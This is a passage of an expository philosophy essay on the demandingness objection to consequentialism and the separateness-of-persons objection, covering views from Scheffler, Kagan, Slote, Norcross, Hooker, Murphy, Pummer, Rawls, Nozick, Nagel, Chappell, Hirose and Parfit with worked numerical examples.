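Most philosophers who discuss the objection live in rich countries and would save a good deal of money if it were sound. This invites a debunking explanation, an account of where a belief comes from that gives us less reason to trust it. Sobel considers the possibility that the intuition behind the objection merely protects privileged people, and that poorer people have picked it up from stories about the heroic, self-made rich. Braddock (2013), in *Defusing the demandingness objection*, argues more generally that our intuitions about demandingness have unreliable causes and that we aren't justified in holding them.

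The suspicion is strongest in cases about money. It explains the kidney case much less well, because both rich and poor people have kidneys and may come to need one. It also does little to explain the judgment that Harriet Tubman did enough, since nobody saves money by thinking so.

Tanyi and Bruder's German survey gives the suspicion little support, since people with less schooling rejected the sacrifices slightly more often than others. But schooling is only a rough guide to wealth, and the respondents all lived in a rich country. A survey of people in places that receive aid would be more useful. They would have an interest in saying that donors must give, so if they agreed that donors are permitted to stop, that would be strong evidence against the suspicion.

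### Whether other theories are just as demanding

Contractualism may appeal to someone who wants to treat everyone as equally important without accepting the demands of utilitarianism. Scanlon's version includes a Rescue Principle, which requires people to prevent something very bad when they can do so at slight or moderate cost. Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, argues that the theory requires much more than this.

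The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article that Ashford co-wrote sets out the reasoning for a principle that requires us to make even a great sacrifice, such as giving away most of our income and much of our spare time, to prevent something very bad from happening to someone. A donor can object that this is a lot to give up. But a person who would otherwise die has a stronger objection to any principle that lets the donor refuse. If the sacrifice is significantly less bad than the death, it's hard to see how the donor could reasonably reject the demanding principle. Sally could make the same argument against Joe.

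Thomas Nagel suspected that no principle of aid would pass Scanlon's test in the world as it is, because the rich could reasonably reject any demanding one and the destitute could reasonably reject any lenient one.

Ashford concludes that contractualist duties to people in need are at present not significantly less demanding than utilitarian ones. She also argues that utilitarianism would become much less demanding in a better world, whereas contractualism would stay very demanding in any world we could realistically bring about. An example in the encyclopedia, drawn partly from her work, suggests how this could happen. Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with modern life, lives under a flight path, and debris from a plane kills him. A utilitarian can weigh the small risk of such deaths against the convenience of millions of passengers, but a contractualist compares Jeb's objection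 with each passenger's separately, and his is by far the strongest. The contractualist must then justify air travel some other way or give it up.

Scanlon accepts that his theory tends towards heavy demands, and he offers the argument about security to limit them. Hills (2010) replies to Ashford that utilitarianism still demands more than Scanlon's contractualism, because it implies very strict duties to wild animals. Scanlon's theory covers only what rational beings owe one another.

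If Ashford is right, contractualists can't cite the burden on affluent donors as a reason to prefer their theory to utilitarianism. Both theories could still require too much, but it is striking that they lead to similar demands from such different starting points. Ashford attributes this to the number of people in desperate need, and considers heavy demands an appropriate response.

### What survives of the objection

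Sobel goes too far in saying that worries about the size of a sacrifice are merely "along for the ride" once we distinguish between requiring and allowing. Even if we accept, for independent reasons, that failing to help is less serious than doing harm, that doesn't by itself explain why Joe may keep his kidney but the man at Singer's pond must ruin his trousers. If either man refused, he would only be failing to help, and someone would die. The obvious difference is how much each would sacrifice by helping. So the size of the sacrifice can help to settle how far the duty to help extends, even if it can't show by itself that act consequentialism is false.

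This gives an affluent donor less of an excuse than she may have hoped for. One donation costs her about as much as the trousers, or perhaps a new suit, and nothing in Joe's case excuses her from making it. Her position begins to resemble his only after she has given a great deal, and then only if her earlier gifts count.

In some cases, the agent can object without relying on any difference between required and permitted costs. York mentions a theory that requires a man to give up his life so that everyone in the world can have a free latte. Unlike in Sally's case, no one would lose nearly as much from his refusal as he would lose by agreeing, so his complaint is the largest even if required and permitted costs count equally. Sobel considers an objection of this kind and replies that it isn't what people usually have in mind, because it would favour Sally over Joe. It is still an objection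 to maximising the good, but it depends on denying that billions of small pleasures can add up to something worth more than a man's life.

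## Versions of the view that ask less

A consequentialist who thinks the maximising rule is too demanding can replace it with one of several alternatives philosophers have proposed and keep the rest of the view. Sobel argues that the demandingness objection gives no good reason to adopt any of them, but a theory can be better than its rivals even if people first adopted it for a bad reason.

### Giving one's own interests extra weight

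An agent-centred prerogative is a permission to give one's own interests more weight than they have from an impartial standpoint. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, suggested letting each person multiply her own gains and losses by some number $M$. She may then choose an act $P$ over an alternative $A$ with a better outcome as long as

$$\text{what others lose if she does } P \;\leq\; M \times \text{what she loses if she does } A.$$

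Suppose $M$ is 10, and a woman could bring others 40 units of well-being by giving up 5 of her own. Her loss counts as 50, which is more than 40, so she may keep the 5 units. If others stood to gain 60, she would have to give up the 5 units. When $M$ is 1, the rule is the same as act consequentialism, and as $M$ grows, it comes closer to letting her do whatever suits her. She may always choose the best outcome, so the prerogative leaves room for supererogatory acts.

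Her choice has to pass this test against every better alternative, and not only against the best one. An example adapted from Mulgan shows why:

| | Good done for others | Cost to the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Give everything | 50 | 10 |
| Give most | 49 | 1 |
| Give nothing | 0 | 0 |

If $M$ is 10, giving nothing passes the test when compared with giving everything, because the 50 units others would gain are less than 10 times the donor's cost of 10. It fails when compared with giving most of her money, because the 49 units others would gain are more than 10 times her cost of 1. She must therefore give most of her money, but she may keep the rest, since giving it would cost her another 9 units and bring others only one more.

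How much less a donor must give under the prerogative depends on $M$. In the earlier logarithmic model, she has £60,000 a year and poor people have £600. If there are so many poor people that her gifts hardly change their incomes, she must give until she has £6,000 left when $M$ is 10. To keep half her income, she needs an $M$ of 50. Scheffler didn't say what $M$ should be, and he called the mathematical precision "wholly artificial".

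Mulgan agrees that a donor's duties should depend somewhat on how well charities work, but objects that once we fix $M$, they depend on it too heavily. Suppose $M$ is 50. If aid became ten times as effective, she would have to give until she was down to £3,000, and if it became a tenth as effective, she would owe nothing. The increase seems easier to accept than he suggests, since most of us would expect donors to give a lot more if the same gift saved ten children instead of one. It's harder to accept that she would owe nothing after the tenfold drop, when her money would still do ten times as much good for someone else as for her.

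### Killing a rich uncle

Kagan (1984) points out in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* that the prerogative depends only on how much people lose, not on how they come to lose it. If a woman may keep 5 units when giving them up would bring others 40, she may also inflict 40 units of harm to gain 5. His example is killing a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Lowering $M$ does not help, because most people think they need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, and any $M$ large enough to permit that refusal also permits the murder.

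In an essay he added to a later edition of the book, Scheffler replied that the two choices don't burden the agent equally, even though $10,000 is at stake in both. Giving up money one already has usually hurts more than going without money one never had. And an inheritance obtained by murder comes with horror, shame and the risk of prison, so most people would be better off without it.

This reply works only for people with ordinary feelings. A nephew who felt no guilt and had a good alibi might still profit from killing his uncle. Scheffler answers that a killing may fail to benefit someone even if he has no qualms about it. Mulgan thinks this gets the explanation backwards, because the main reason not to kill one's uncle for money is surely not that it would be bad for oneself.

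Scheffler also observes that a general practice of killing for profit would be catastrophic, whereas a general practice of keeping one's money is merely bad. But he admits that no single murder has such effects, and the prerogative applies to acts one at a time.

His other suggestion is to change the rule so that people may give their own interests extra weight only if this doesn't harm anyone. This protects the uncle, but it requires a reason for treating harming as worse than failing to help, which Scheffler had hoped to do without. He suggests that bans on harming are easier to teach and obey than duties to prevent harm. Mulgan asks why such reasons, if they are strong enough, wouldn't also support a ban on harming people even when doing so leads to the best outcome.

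Scheffler's revised rule has no such ban. Joe may refuse to give up his kidney, because his loss of 10 counts as 100, which is more than the 50 Sally loses by dying. But moving the kidney makes things better overall, so if nobody else is affected, Sally may take it by force. Anyone who thought Joe could refuse because it's his kidney will find this a strange kind of permission.

Kagan also doubts that there is a good reason for the prerogative. Scheffler argued that people naturally care about their own projects far more than those projects matter impartially, and that a moral theory can reasonably reflect this by not requiring them always to do what is best. Kagan replies that a tendency to favour ourselves doesn't show that we are permitted to, and that if it did, it would justify complete selfishness.

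### Settling for good enough

Michael Slote proposes satisficing, an idea he borrowed from economics. A person selling a house may accept a good offer instead of holding out for the highest. Many consequentialists would approve of this as a way to save time and worry. Slote goes further and says an agent may choose a good enough outcome even when she knows which one is best and could just as easily bring it about.

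Slote imagines that a warrior dies and the gods grant him a wish. The warrior asks them to make his family fairly well off. They ask whether he means as well off as possible, and he says that fairly well off would be good enough. Slote thinks the warrior does nothing wrong.

Mulgan points out that the warrior could also have asked the gods to help everyone living in poverty. He imagines a man, Achilles, locked in a room with a keypad. Whatever number Achilles types, that many people will escape poverty and the door will open. Every number takes the same effort to type. Achilles types a large number, but one well below the number of poor people, and says that this is good enough.

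If "good enough" refers to the total good he does, satisficing implies that what he does is permissible. If it means that each person he could help must end up well enough off, he has to help them all. But everyone else then has to do the same, as far as they can, which is about as demanding as maximising.

Bradley (2006) argues in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* that every version of satisficing also allows people to prevent a better outcome for no good reason. Suppose saving eight children counts as good enough, and a lorry is about to deliver medicine that will save ten. A woman lets down its tyres, so the medicine reaches only eight of them in time. Two children die and she gains nothing, but the outcome is still good enough, so satisficing can permit what she did. Bradley thinks versions that take account of the agent's own sacrifice fail too.

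When we say someone has done enough, we are often thinking of her effort. Mulgan describes two doctors in an overcrowded emergency ward. Steady treats some of the patients and stops because she is exhausted. Speedy treats twice as many and stops while she is still fresh, leaving a few who need urgent care untreated. Only Steady is entitled to rest, even though Speedy has done more good.

Richard Yetter Chappell bases a version of satisficing on this thought. As Slater explains in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, the theory limits how much willpower a situation can demand of someone, but requires her to do at least as much good as she could with the effort she makes. This handles the cases of Achilles, who could have helped everyone with the same effort, and the woman at the lorry. Slater still rejects the theory, partly because people need willpower to avoid doing harm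 as well as to help. If a violent man would need more willpower than the limit to stop himself from hitting someone, the theory seems to allow him to do it.

### Better and worse, without right and wrong

Alastair Norcross's scalar consequentialism removes the line between right and wrong. On this view, acts are only better or worse than their alternatives, and morality requires nothing. Giving £100 is better than giving £50 and worse than giving £200. This fits the case of Harriet Tubman, who could have done even more good but did nothing wrong by not doing it. The view also doesn't have to defend a particular threshold. If morality required people to give 10 per cent of their income, the step from 9 to 10 per cent would matter a great deal morally and the step from 10 to 11 not at all, although the two might do almost equal good.

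A theory without requirements can still guide people, because it ranks the options and someone who wants to do good can use the ranking. Norcross thinks we lose nothing by saying that murder is very bad instead of wrong, because its badness gives us just as much reason not to do it. The theory is less useful to a donor who wants to know whether she has given enough, because it implies only what she already knew, that giving more would be better.

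In *Rethinking Demandingness*, Case (2016) uses Norcross's answer to argue against him. If badness gives as much reason as wrongness, then scalar consequentialism gives us a decisive reason not to murder for money. But for a consequentialist, the reason not to murder and the reason to give to famine relief both come from the value of the outcomes. Case concludes that the scalar view also gives us a decisive reason to donate all our spare income, as the maximising view does.

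He thinks a theory's demandingness depends on what it gives us most reason to do, whether or not it uses the word "required". His analogy is a burdensome law that nobody enforces and everybody considers useless. The law requires a lot, but it would be odd to worry about it. On this view, satisficing may also be no less demanding, because it ranks acts in the same way and only changes which of them count as wrong.

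An obvious reply is that wrong acts deserve blame and guilt, while merely second-best acts do not. Case answers that a maximiser need not believe this. Smart, for example, thought we should ask only whom it would be useful to blame. But many people do believe it, and for them the change matters, because a donor who stops at 10 per cent no longer has anything to feel guilty about.

Still, neither satisficing nor the scalar view gives her any more reason to spend money on herself. If her complaint was that her own life should count for more when she decides what to do, Scheffler's prerogative comes closer to answering it.

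### The best code for ordinary people

Rule consequentialists use consequences to choose a moral code and then judge acts by the code. According to Brad Hooker, the best code is the one that would produce the most well-being if about 90 per cent of people accepted it. Accepting a code means obeying it, wanting to follow it, and disapproving of people who break it.

Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, explains why rule consequentialism should ask less of people. Ordinary people care especially about themselves and their families, so getting most of them to accept a very demanding code would take enormous effort, which counts against the code. Suppose that a code requiring people to give half their income would do 100 units of good, but the effort of instilling it would cancel out 60. A code requiring a tenth would do 70 units of good, with only 10 cancelled out.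 The easier code does more good overall, 60 units against 40, so a person who gives a tenth has done her duty.

Most people don't actually follow such a code, so Hooker adds a duty to do more when this would prevent a disaster. To limit that duty, he adopts Cullity's aggregative approach, which counts a donor's earlier gifts towards what she owes. This again raises the question of why those gifts should count against the next child. Hooker can answer that the limit comes from the benefits of having everyone accept such a rule. That explains why the rule is good to teach, but it explains less well why the donor should follow it when she could easily save another child and very few people around her accept it.

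Mulgan criticised Hooker's view in 1994, partly because it might not be so lenient. If everyone well off gave 10 per cent, starvation might end, but giving more would still help poor people more than it hurt the donors. He later developed his own version of rule consequentialism, in which the best moral outlook is the one it would be best to teach the next generation.

Sauchelli has three doubts about Hooker's and Mulgan's theories. One applies mainly to Mulgan, who wants morality to be justifiable to people in "broken futures", where climate change or another disaster has made water and food scarce. These people would probably reject much of what we now spend on ourselves as unjustified, so his theory may be very demanding for the present generation.

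He also questions whether a demanding code would be so hard to teach. Buddhist novices learn that there is no lasting self, and people have come to accept human sacrifice, witch hunts and suicide attacks. These examples are weaker than they look, because witch hunts and human sacrifices mostly harmed people other than the believers, and few people become monks or suicide attackers. The objection threatens Hooker's view only if a demanding code would be easy to instil in nine people out of ten.

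Sauchelli also has a more fundamental doubt about how the theory explains what people are free to do. Suppose a man spends fifteen minutes counting the blades of grass on his lawn when he could be helping his local community. According to the theory, if he may do this, it is because teaching people not to would be too burdensome. That seems to be the wrong explanation, since how hard a rule is to teach may have little to do with whether he should be free to ignore it.

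To repair the theory, Sauchelli suggests counting a difficulty only when it comes from human nature, meaning the traits people typically have because of how our species evolved. The difficulty of following a rule against caring specially for one's own children would then count. But aggression may be natural too, and we wouldn't want a moral code to be more lenient with violent people because they find restraint hard. Sauchelli accepts that his repair needs a way to choose which traits matter. He doesn't think it would be a serious fault if these theories were very demanding for people now, since future generations may otherwise bear the burden.

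### Fair shares

Liam Murphy objects that the maximising rule is unfair because it makes people who do their part also do the part of those who don't. He proposes that a person should never have to sacrifice more than she would if everyone did as they should. Within that limit, she must do as much good as she can. This revives the argument, which Singer rejected, for giving only one's £5 share.

Imagine two children drowning in a pond and two adults on the bank. If both adults helped, each would save one child and ruin a pair of trousers. One walks away. The other wades in, saves a child, and then has to decide whether to go back for the other child.

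If her trousers are already ruined and a second rescue would involve no further sacrifice, Murphy's principle requires it. But if going back would make her miss an expensive flight, the principle allows her to leave the second child to drown, because she has already sacrificed as much as she would have if the other adult had stayed.

This is very hard to believe. The man who walked away has treated her unfairly, and she may have a good claim against him for the price of the flight. But the child has done nothing unfair to her, and he will die if she insists on doing no more than her share.

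Famines raise a similar difficulty. Mulgan compares a famine that nobody caused with one that happened because merchants refused to sell their grain to people who needed it. If everyone had acted as well as possible, the second famine would never have happened, so on Murphy's principle nobody owes its victims anything. Murphy suggests separate rules against violence and theft, so that a famine caused by soldiers burning crops would not count as a failure to help. But these rules don't cover the merchants, who neither attacked nor robbed anyone. Most of us think we still have a duty to feed hungry people even if someone else could have prevented their hunger.

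A fair share could also be large. Mulgan points out that gifts would keep doing good after ending starvation, until further giving harmed donors as much as it helped others. In the logarithmic model, with ten poor people for every rich one, that point comes when everyone has £6,000. The share would be smaller if there were more rich people.

### All or nothing

Joe Horton has raised a problem that suggests that, even if some good deeds are optional, a person who chooses to do one is not always free to choose which. In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, Pummer (2019) gives a version in which two children are in mortal danger. You can do nothing, lose both your arms saving one child, or lose both your arms saving both children.

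It seems permissible to do nothing, because losing your arms is such a great sacrifice. It also seems wrong to save only one child, because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. But then your only permissible options are to save both and to save neither. Suppose you dislike one of the children and are not going to save both. It appears to follow that you ought to save neither, and so let a child you were willing to save die.

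Scheffler's prerogative runs into this problem. Suppose losing your arms is a loss of 20 units to you and each child's life is worth 60. With $M$ at 10, your loss counts as 200 and the children's as 120, so you may do nothing. But you may not save only one child, because saving the other as well would prevent a loss of 60 and add nothing to your own loss for $M$ to multiply. Satisficing can give the opposite answers. If saving one child is good enough, you may save just one, but you may not do nothing. The scalar view avoids the problem because it only ranks the options, with saving both best, saving one next best and doing nothing worst.

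Pummer's solution is to make some permissions conditional. Saving only one child is wrong, but it is permissible given that you aren't going to save both. If you won't do the best thing, you should either do the next best or do nothing. This removes the advice to let both children die, but it still implies that someone who gives up her arms to save one child acts wrongly, while someone who stays at home does not. Even if we call her act wrong, it would be strange to think worse of her than of him.

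The problem also applies to giving money. Suppose a woman has no duty to give $5,000 to charity but decides to do so. One charity would save one life with it and another would save two. If she doesn't mind which charity gets the money, the reasoning about the children implies that she must choose the one that would save two. She can therefore reject a general duty to maximise the good and still have a duty to do the most good she can with whatever she gives.

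However, choosing the better charity sometimes involves a sacrifice. She may want to support a hospice because it cared for her mother, and sending the money elsewhere might reduce her well-being by 2 units. With $M$ at 10, this loss counts as 20. That would excuse her for passing over a charity that did slightly more good, but not one that would save another life worth 60. If she would otherwise give nothing, it's still better that she gives to the hospice.

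## The separateness of persons

A donor decides how much of her own well-being to give up, but someone who maximises the good must also decide who else will lose, as when Jane had to make Mary lose ten units so that John could gain twenty-one. Many philosophers think such choices reveal a mistake, whatever the agent herself sacrifices. They accuse utilitarians of treating a whole society as if it were a single person.

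### The prudence analogy

A sensible person puts up with an hour at the dentist to avoid weeks of toothache. Both the pain and the relief are hers, so she is better off overall. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, shows how naturally this reasoning leads to utilitarianism. If one person may balance her losses against her gains, it seems a society may do the same with the losses and gains of its members.

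The columns of the table below can represent either two periods of one life or two people, Ann and Ben, who start out equally well off.

| | Next year, or Ann | This week, or Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | +10 | −6 | +4 |
| Option B | +1 | +1 | +2 |

For one person, option A is the prudent choice, because a bad week leads to a much better year. A utilitarian also chooses A for Ann and Ben, since the totals are the same. But Ben loses six units and gets none of Ann's ten, so nothing compensates him. The two cases differ because different people have different lives to lead, so a gain to one does not make up for a loss to another. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons.

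Steuwer's *One by One* gives a more lifelike pair of cases, inspired by Thomas Nagel. Parents can get treatment for their disabled child only by moving to the city. If the move would be hard on that child, they should go only if it does the child more good than harm. If it would instead be hard on the child's able-bodied sibling, they may plausibly go even if the sibling would lose somewhat more than the disabled child would gain. So taking separateness seriously doesn't always protect the person who would lose, and here it allows the parents to impose a loss that a utilitarian would forbid.

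The moral philosopher Richard Price raised this complaint in 1758, three decades before Bentham's main book on utilitarianism. He considered the view that justice consists only in promoting general happiness, and asked how, on that view, making many people miserable so that a greater number could be happy would differ from giving one being more enjoyment than suffering.

### Rawls, Nozick and Nagel

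Rawls gave the objection its best-known form in a book first published in 1971. He describes an imaginary spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own, combines them into one system, and then satisfies as much of that system as he can. This makes choosing for a society like choosing for oneself, and Rawls concludes that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

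Rawls argues that the right principle for regulating something depends on what that thing is. A society consists of many people with separate aims, so we shouldn't expect a rule designed for one person to suit it. He instead proposes the principles that people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. He thinks these principles would protect everyone's basic liberties first, and then make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

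Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, also begins with the dentist, but he focuses more on the use of people for others' benefit. He points out that when we make Ben suffer a loss for Ann's benefit, we only use Ben and benefit Ann, and no "social entity" gains from its own sacrifice. Nozick concludes that morality includes side constraints, which are limits on what we may do to people in pursuit of any goal, however good.

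These constraints rule out adding up violations of rights, as well as adding up well-being. Suppose a mob will go on killing and burning unless the authorities punish an innocent man. Someone who aimed to minimise violations of rights would punish him, because the mob would otherwise violate far more. Nozick would forbid it, because he thinks the man's rights limit what the authorities may do, even to protect other people's rights.

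Nagel was more interested in what people could say to one another. As Steuwer explains, Nagel argued in 1970 that treating different people's interests as if they belonged to one person distorts their competing claims. He later suggested looking at each outcome from everyone's point of view and choosing the one least unacceptable to the person who objects to it most, though he doubted that this was a complete solution.

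Nagel, Rawls and Nozick would all object to how the utilitarian chooses between A and B, but their reasons for objecting to A differ, and not all of them would object to it in every case. Nagel's suggestion favours B, because Ben at −6 has more to complain about than Ann at +1. Rawls's principles apply to institutions, and they would favour a society that resembled B if Ben represented the worst-off group. On Nozick's view, nobody may take the six units from Ben by force, but if Ben will lose them through illness, his right against force doesn't oblige anyone to help him.

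Ben would be seven units worse off under A than under B, but Ann would be nine units worse off under B than under A. If the strength of a complaint depended only on how much a person stood to lose, Ann's would be stronger. To favour Ben, we also have to count how badly off he would end up, which is a further moral judgement that doesn't follow just from the fact that Ann and Ben are different people.

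Rawls's remark about fusing people together is partly a criticism of one argument for utilitarianism, which a utilitarian can do without. Sidgwick denied that we can reason from prudence to utilitarianism, because he thought the distinction between persons was fundamental to what it is rational for an individual to seek. R. M. Hare, another utilitarian, started from equal concern for everyone and argued that this simply means giving equal weight to everyone's interests. A critic of Sidgwick or Hare has to show that A is the wrong choice for Ann and Ben, whatever argument a utilitarian uses to reach it.

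### Compensation

Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, distinguish three arguments for treating trade-offs between people differently from trade-offs within a life. The usual one is about compensation:

1. We may impose a loss on someone only if that person gets a greater benefit in return.
2. Ben gets nothing in return for his six units.
3. So we may not choose option A.

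Utilitarians can accept that nobody compensates Ben, because they reject the first premise. In Chappell and Meissner's view, utilitarians can recognise that Ann and Ben are different people while denying that this gives Ben a veto over anything that would leave him worse off. Most of us also deny that people have such a veto, since we think a government may tax people on high incomes to help people in need. Rawls's own principles often require uncompensated sacrifices from the rich.

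David Brink argues that if morality never required a sacrifice without compensation, nobody would have a duty to help anyone else at their own expense. The man in Singer's pond example would be permitted to let the child drown, because nothing would compensate him for ruining his trousers.

Nozick would not accept the example of taxes, because he thinks that forcing people to contribute to others' welfare violates their rights. He could also avoid the problem at the pond by saying only that nobody may *force* an uncompensated loss on another person. But this reply relies again on the difference between what Joe ought to give and what Sally may take from him. The separateness of persons doesn't explain that difference, since Joe and Sally are just as separate when he gives her the kidney as when she takes it.

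A utilitarian might also argue that Ben would have agreed to A in advance. Suppose he had an equal chance of ending up in either position. Option A would then be worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-6) = 2$$

units to him on average, and option B only 1. If he didn't mind risk and cared only about his own prospects, he would choose A. Nagel raised a doubt about arguments of this kind, including Rawls's, which is that they may treat different people's lives as if they were merely possible lives of one chooser. Ben's bad outcome is not just something that might have happened to Ann. He actually has to live with it.

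Temkin (2009) suggests that thinking about separateness may have led some people to confuse compensation with moral balancing. The first premise seems to rest on this confusion. Nothing compensates Ben for his loss, but whether Ann's gain is important enough to justify that loss is a separate question.

### Fungibility

Critics also object that utilitarians treat people as fungible, meaning replaceable without regret. Singer described the idea by comparing sentient beings to receptacles for something valuable. On this view, it doesn't matter if one receptacle breaks, as long as we can transfer its contents to another without spilling any.

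In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell imagines Connie, a consequentialist who has enough anti-venom to save only one of two poison victims. She looks at their pleading faces, sees that total well-being will be the same whichever she saves, and feels completely indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens.

Chappell is a utilitarian, but he agrees that Connie makes a deep moral mistake. He thinks her only basic desire is to maximise total well-being, which makes her treat each victim as a means to that total. He calls the theory that matches her attitude token-monistic, because it gives value in itself to only one thing. In his own token-pluralistic version, each person's well-being has separate value in itself. A better Connie would therefore want to save each victim for that victim's own sake, and would feel torn between them even though neither has a stronger claim.

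On this view, a larger gain can outweigh a loss without cancelling it. Someone who chooses A has something to regret for Ben's sake, unlike someone who spends $5 to make $10, who wanted the money only as part of her wealth. Chappell and Meissner compare this to the case of an art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others. She thinks it was worth doing, but she still misses the painting that burned.

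This lets a utilitarian recognise the difference between the two readings of the table. Chappell suggests we may find on reflection that we treat our own interests at different times as fungible. A patient needn't mourn the comfortable hour she gave up to see the dentist. In the case of Ann and Ben, the utilitarian still chooses A, but she will feel the loss.

Ben may not find much comfort in that, since he loses six units whatever anyone feels about it. Chappell accepts that critics may still think utilitarians make the wrong choices, but he denies that weighing one person's interests against another's in itself treats anyone as a mere means. He seems right. A mother who can take only one of her two sick children to a distant hospital has to weigh their interests, and she doesn't value either child merely as a means.

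It's harder to have a separate desire for the good of each person we have never heard of. Chappell says that a general desire for the welfare of strangers can stand in for the particular desires we would have if we knew them, and he thinks this still shows respect for each of them. But someone who gives to a malaria charity will never know which children sleep under the nets she pays for, so this general desire has to guide nearly all her giving. In practice she may reason much as Connie did, even if she would feel differently if she met the children.

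The image of receptacles also raises a question about death. If only the total matters, it seems we should welcome the sudden death of a young woman as long as a slightly happier person comes into existence in her place. Chappell replies that death is bad partly because it cuts short a person's plans and projects, and a utilitarian can count that as a further loss. This answers the case of a slightly happier replacement, but if the further loss is finite, a sufficiently happy replacement would still make up for it.

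### Whether separateness forbids adding

Some critics go further and say that we shouldn't add up different people's benefits and harms at all. In 1940 C. S. Lewis, writing about why God allows suffering, considered two people with equally bad toothaches. He denied that there is twice as much pain, because nobody feels a toothache twice as bad. He concluded that the universe can never contain more suffering than one person can feel. John Taurek argued in 1977 that we have no duty to save a larger group of people rather than a smaller one from the same harm.

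Lewis was right that nobody feels the combined pain, but that doesn't make the second toothache unimportant. In *Libertarianism Without Foundations*, Nagel (1981) similarly replied to Nozick that we can balance gains and losses between people without imagining a social entity that has them all. We need only believe, for example, that it is worse if ten people suffer a harm than if one person does. Nagel had pressed the separateness objection himself, so he evidently didn't think it ruled out all balancing.

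Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, considers several interpretations of separateness and argues that none of them gives us grounds for rejecting aggregation. Two conditions he discusses can even support saving the greater number without treating anyone's life as part of a larger quantity. Suppose Ann is stranded on one rock, Ben and Cal are on another, and a boat can reach only one rock before the tide comes in:

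1. Saving only Ann would be as good as saving only Ben, because the outcomes differ only in who survives.
2. Saving Ben and Cal would be better than saving only Ben, because it is better for Cal and worse for nobody.
3. So saving Ben and Cal would be better than saving only Ann.

A critic who rejects the first step must say either that it matters which of two strangers survives, or that neither outcome can be better than, worse than or as good as the other.

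Norcross (2008), in *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, argues that the separateness objection combines two different claims. The first, which he considers untenable, is that we can't add up harms and benefits to find out which outcome is better. The second is that even when an outcome is better, adding doesn't settle whether we may bring it about. He says this claim relies on distinctions that almost all consequentialists reject.

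A pair of cases from Philippa Foot, which Norcross cites, helps to show why. In one, a rescuer can save either five people from drowning or one person elsewhere. In the other, she can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Most people would save the five in the first case but refuse to drive over the person in the second. The numbers are the same in both, so they object to killing the person rather than to adding up the lives saved and lost.

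It's also possible to add up well-being and still prefer B for Ann and Ben. Hirose gives an example of a principle that subtracts something for inequality. Where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are two people's levels of well-being, the value of an outcome is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2) - \tfrac{1}{4}\,|w_1 - w_2|.$$

If Ann and Ben both start at zero, option A scores $2 - 4 = -2$ and option B scores $1 - 0 = 1$, so B is better. The penalty applies only to inequality between people, so a person choosing for herself can still go to the dentist. Similarly, Brink (1993) argues in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory* that a view can aggregate and still respect separateness if it gives priority to people who are worse off.

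These principles are not strictly utilitarian, because they don't weigh everyone's well-being equally, but a consequentialist can accept them. They may still be incomplete. *Egalitarianism and the separateness of persons* argues that a concern with unequal outcomes alone cannot explain why it matters morally whether a trade-off is within one life or between lives. A view that also gives weight to unfair inequalities in people's prospects can explain this, as can one that compares the strength of people's competing claims.

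Giving priority to the worse off also won't always protect Ben, because enough people in Ann's position could still outweigh him. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how small their gains are. Brink (2020), in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, concludes that separateness raises the question of when to aggregate without settling it. He favours aggregating in some cases and not in others.

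In a 2025 essay, *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell argues that only people who aggregate respect the separateness of persons. He compares Amy, who wants each person to flourish, with Jim, whose only moral desire is for the worst-off person to do as well as possible. Jim stops caring about someone's suffering as soon as he finds somebody who is worse off. Amy still cares about both, and because she has an independent desire for each person to flourish, two people's suffering troubles her more than one's.

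Amy is the better person, but few opponents of aggregation are like Jim. An opponent could care about Ann, Ben and Cal separately, listen to what each could say against an option, and act on the strongest complaint. She would still care about the others while doubting that their complaints become stronger when combined. Amy's kindness doesn't show that they do.

### How deep the separation goes

Critics of utilitarianism usually assume that the boundary between two lives is much deeper than any boundary within one life. Parfit (1973) questioned this, arguing that being the same person over time consists only in continuity of body and mind. In his view, two psychological relations matter most. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity is a chain of such links, so a woman of eighty may be continuous with the girl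 she was at eight even if she remembers almost nothing from that year.

The relations that make the old woman the same person as the girl can be strong or weak, even though we say that she either is or isn't that girl. If nothing deeper than these relations unites a life, the boundaries between lives may matter less than we supposed. Parfit thought this gave consequentialism some support, because it makes it seem less important whether Ben bears a burden for his own later benefit or for Ann's.

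Parfit's view could make some trade-offs within a life harder to justify, rather than making trade-offs between people easier to justify. Suppose the girl gives up most of her childhood to train for a career that will mainly benefit her in old age. If the girl and the old woman she becomes are only weakly connected, we may doubt whether the old woman's gains compensate the girl.

We have other reasons to doubt that prudence is just addition. The philosopher John Findlay observed that a bad ending can spoil a holiday, while we may remember a holiday that began badly as a good one. Temkin argues that adding up the good and bad in a life is often a deeply implausible way to judge its overall value. If so, the utilitarian analogy fails even before utilitarians extend it from one person to many.

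Parfit's view also leaves most trade-offs within a life very different from most trade-offs between strangers. Next year, this week's dental patient will remember the appointment and have much the same character and plans, whereas Ben will have no such links to Ann. *Natural Separateness* (2009) accepts that the separateness of persons is metaphysically shallow but argues, against Parfit, that it still matters morally. That seems reasonable, since many things of great moral importance, including friendship, also come in degrees and don't depend on a deep metaphysical fact.

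### A version that consequentialists cannot escape

Chappell's separate values and Hirose's penalty for inequality both change how consequentialists value outcomes. Fischer (2024), in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, thinks existing versions of the objection are often unclear or too easy to avoid, because they attack parts of the theory that its defenders can revise. She directs her own version at something consequentialists can't give up.

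Consequentialists decide how to act by ranking outcomes, and an outcome often includes more than one person. If a consequentialist ranks outcomes that affect both Ann and Ben, she groups them together before she adds anything up. Fischer thinks this grouping itself violates the separateness of persons. Giving more weight to Ben doesn't help, because she is still ranking outcomes that include them both.

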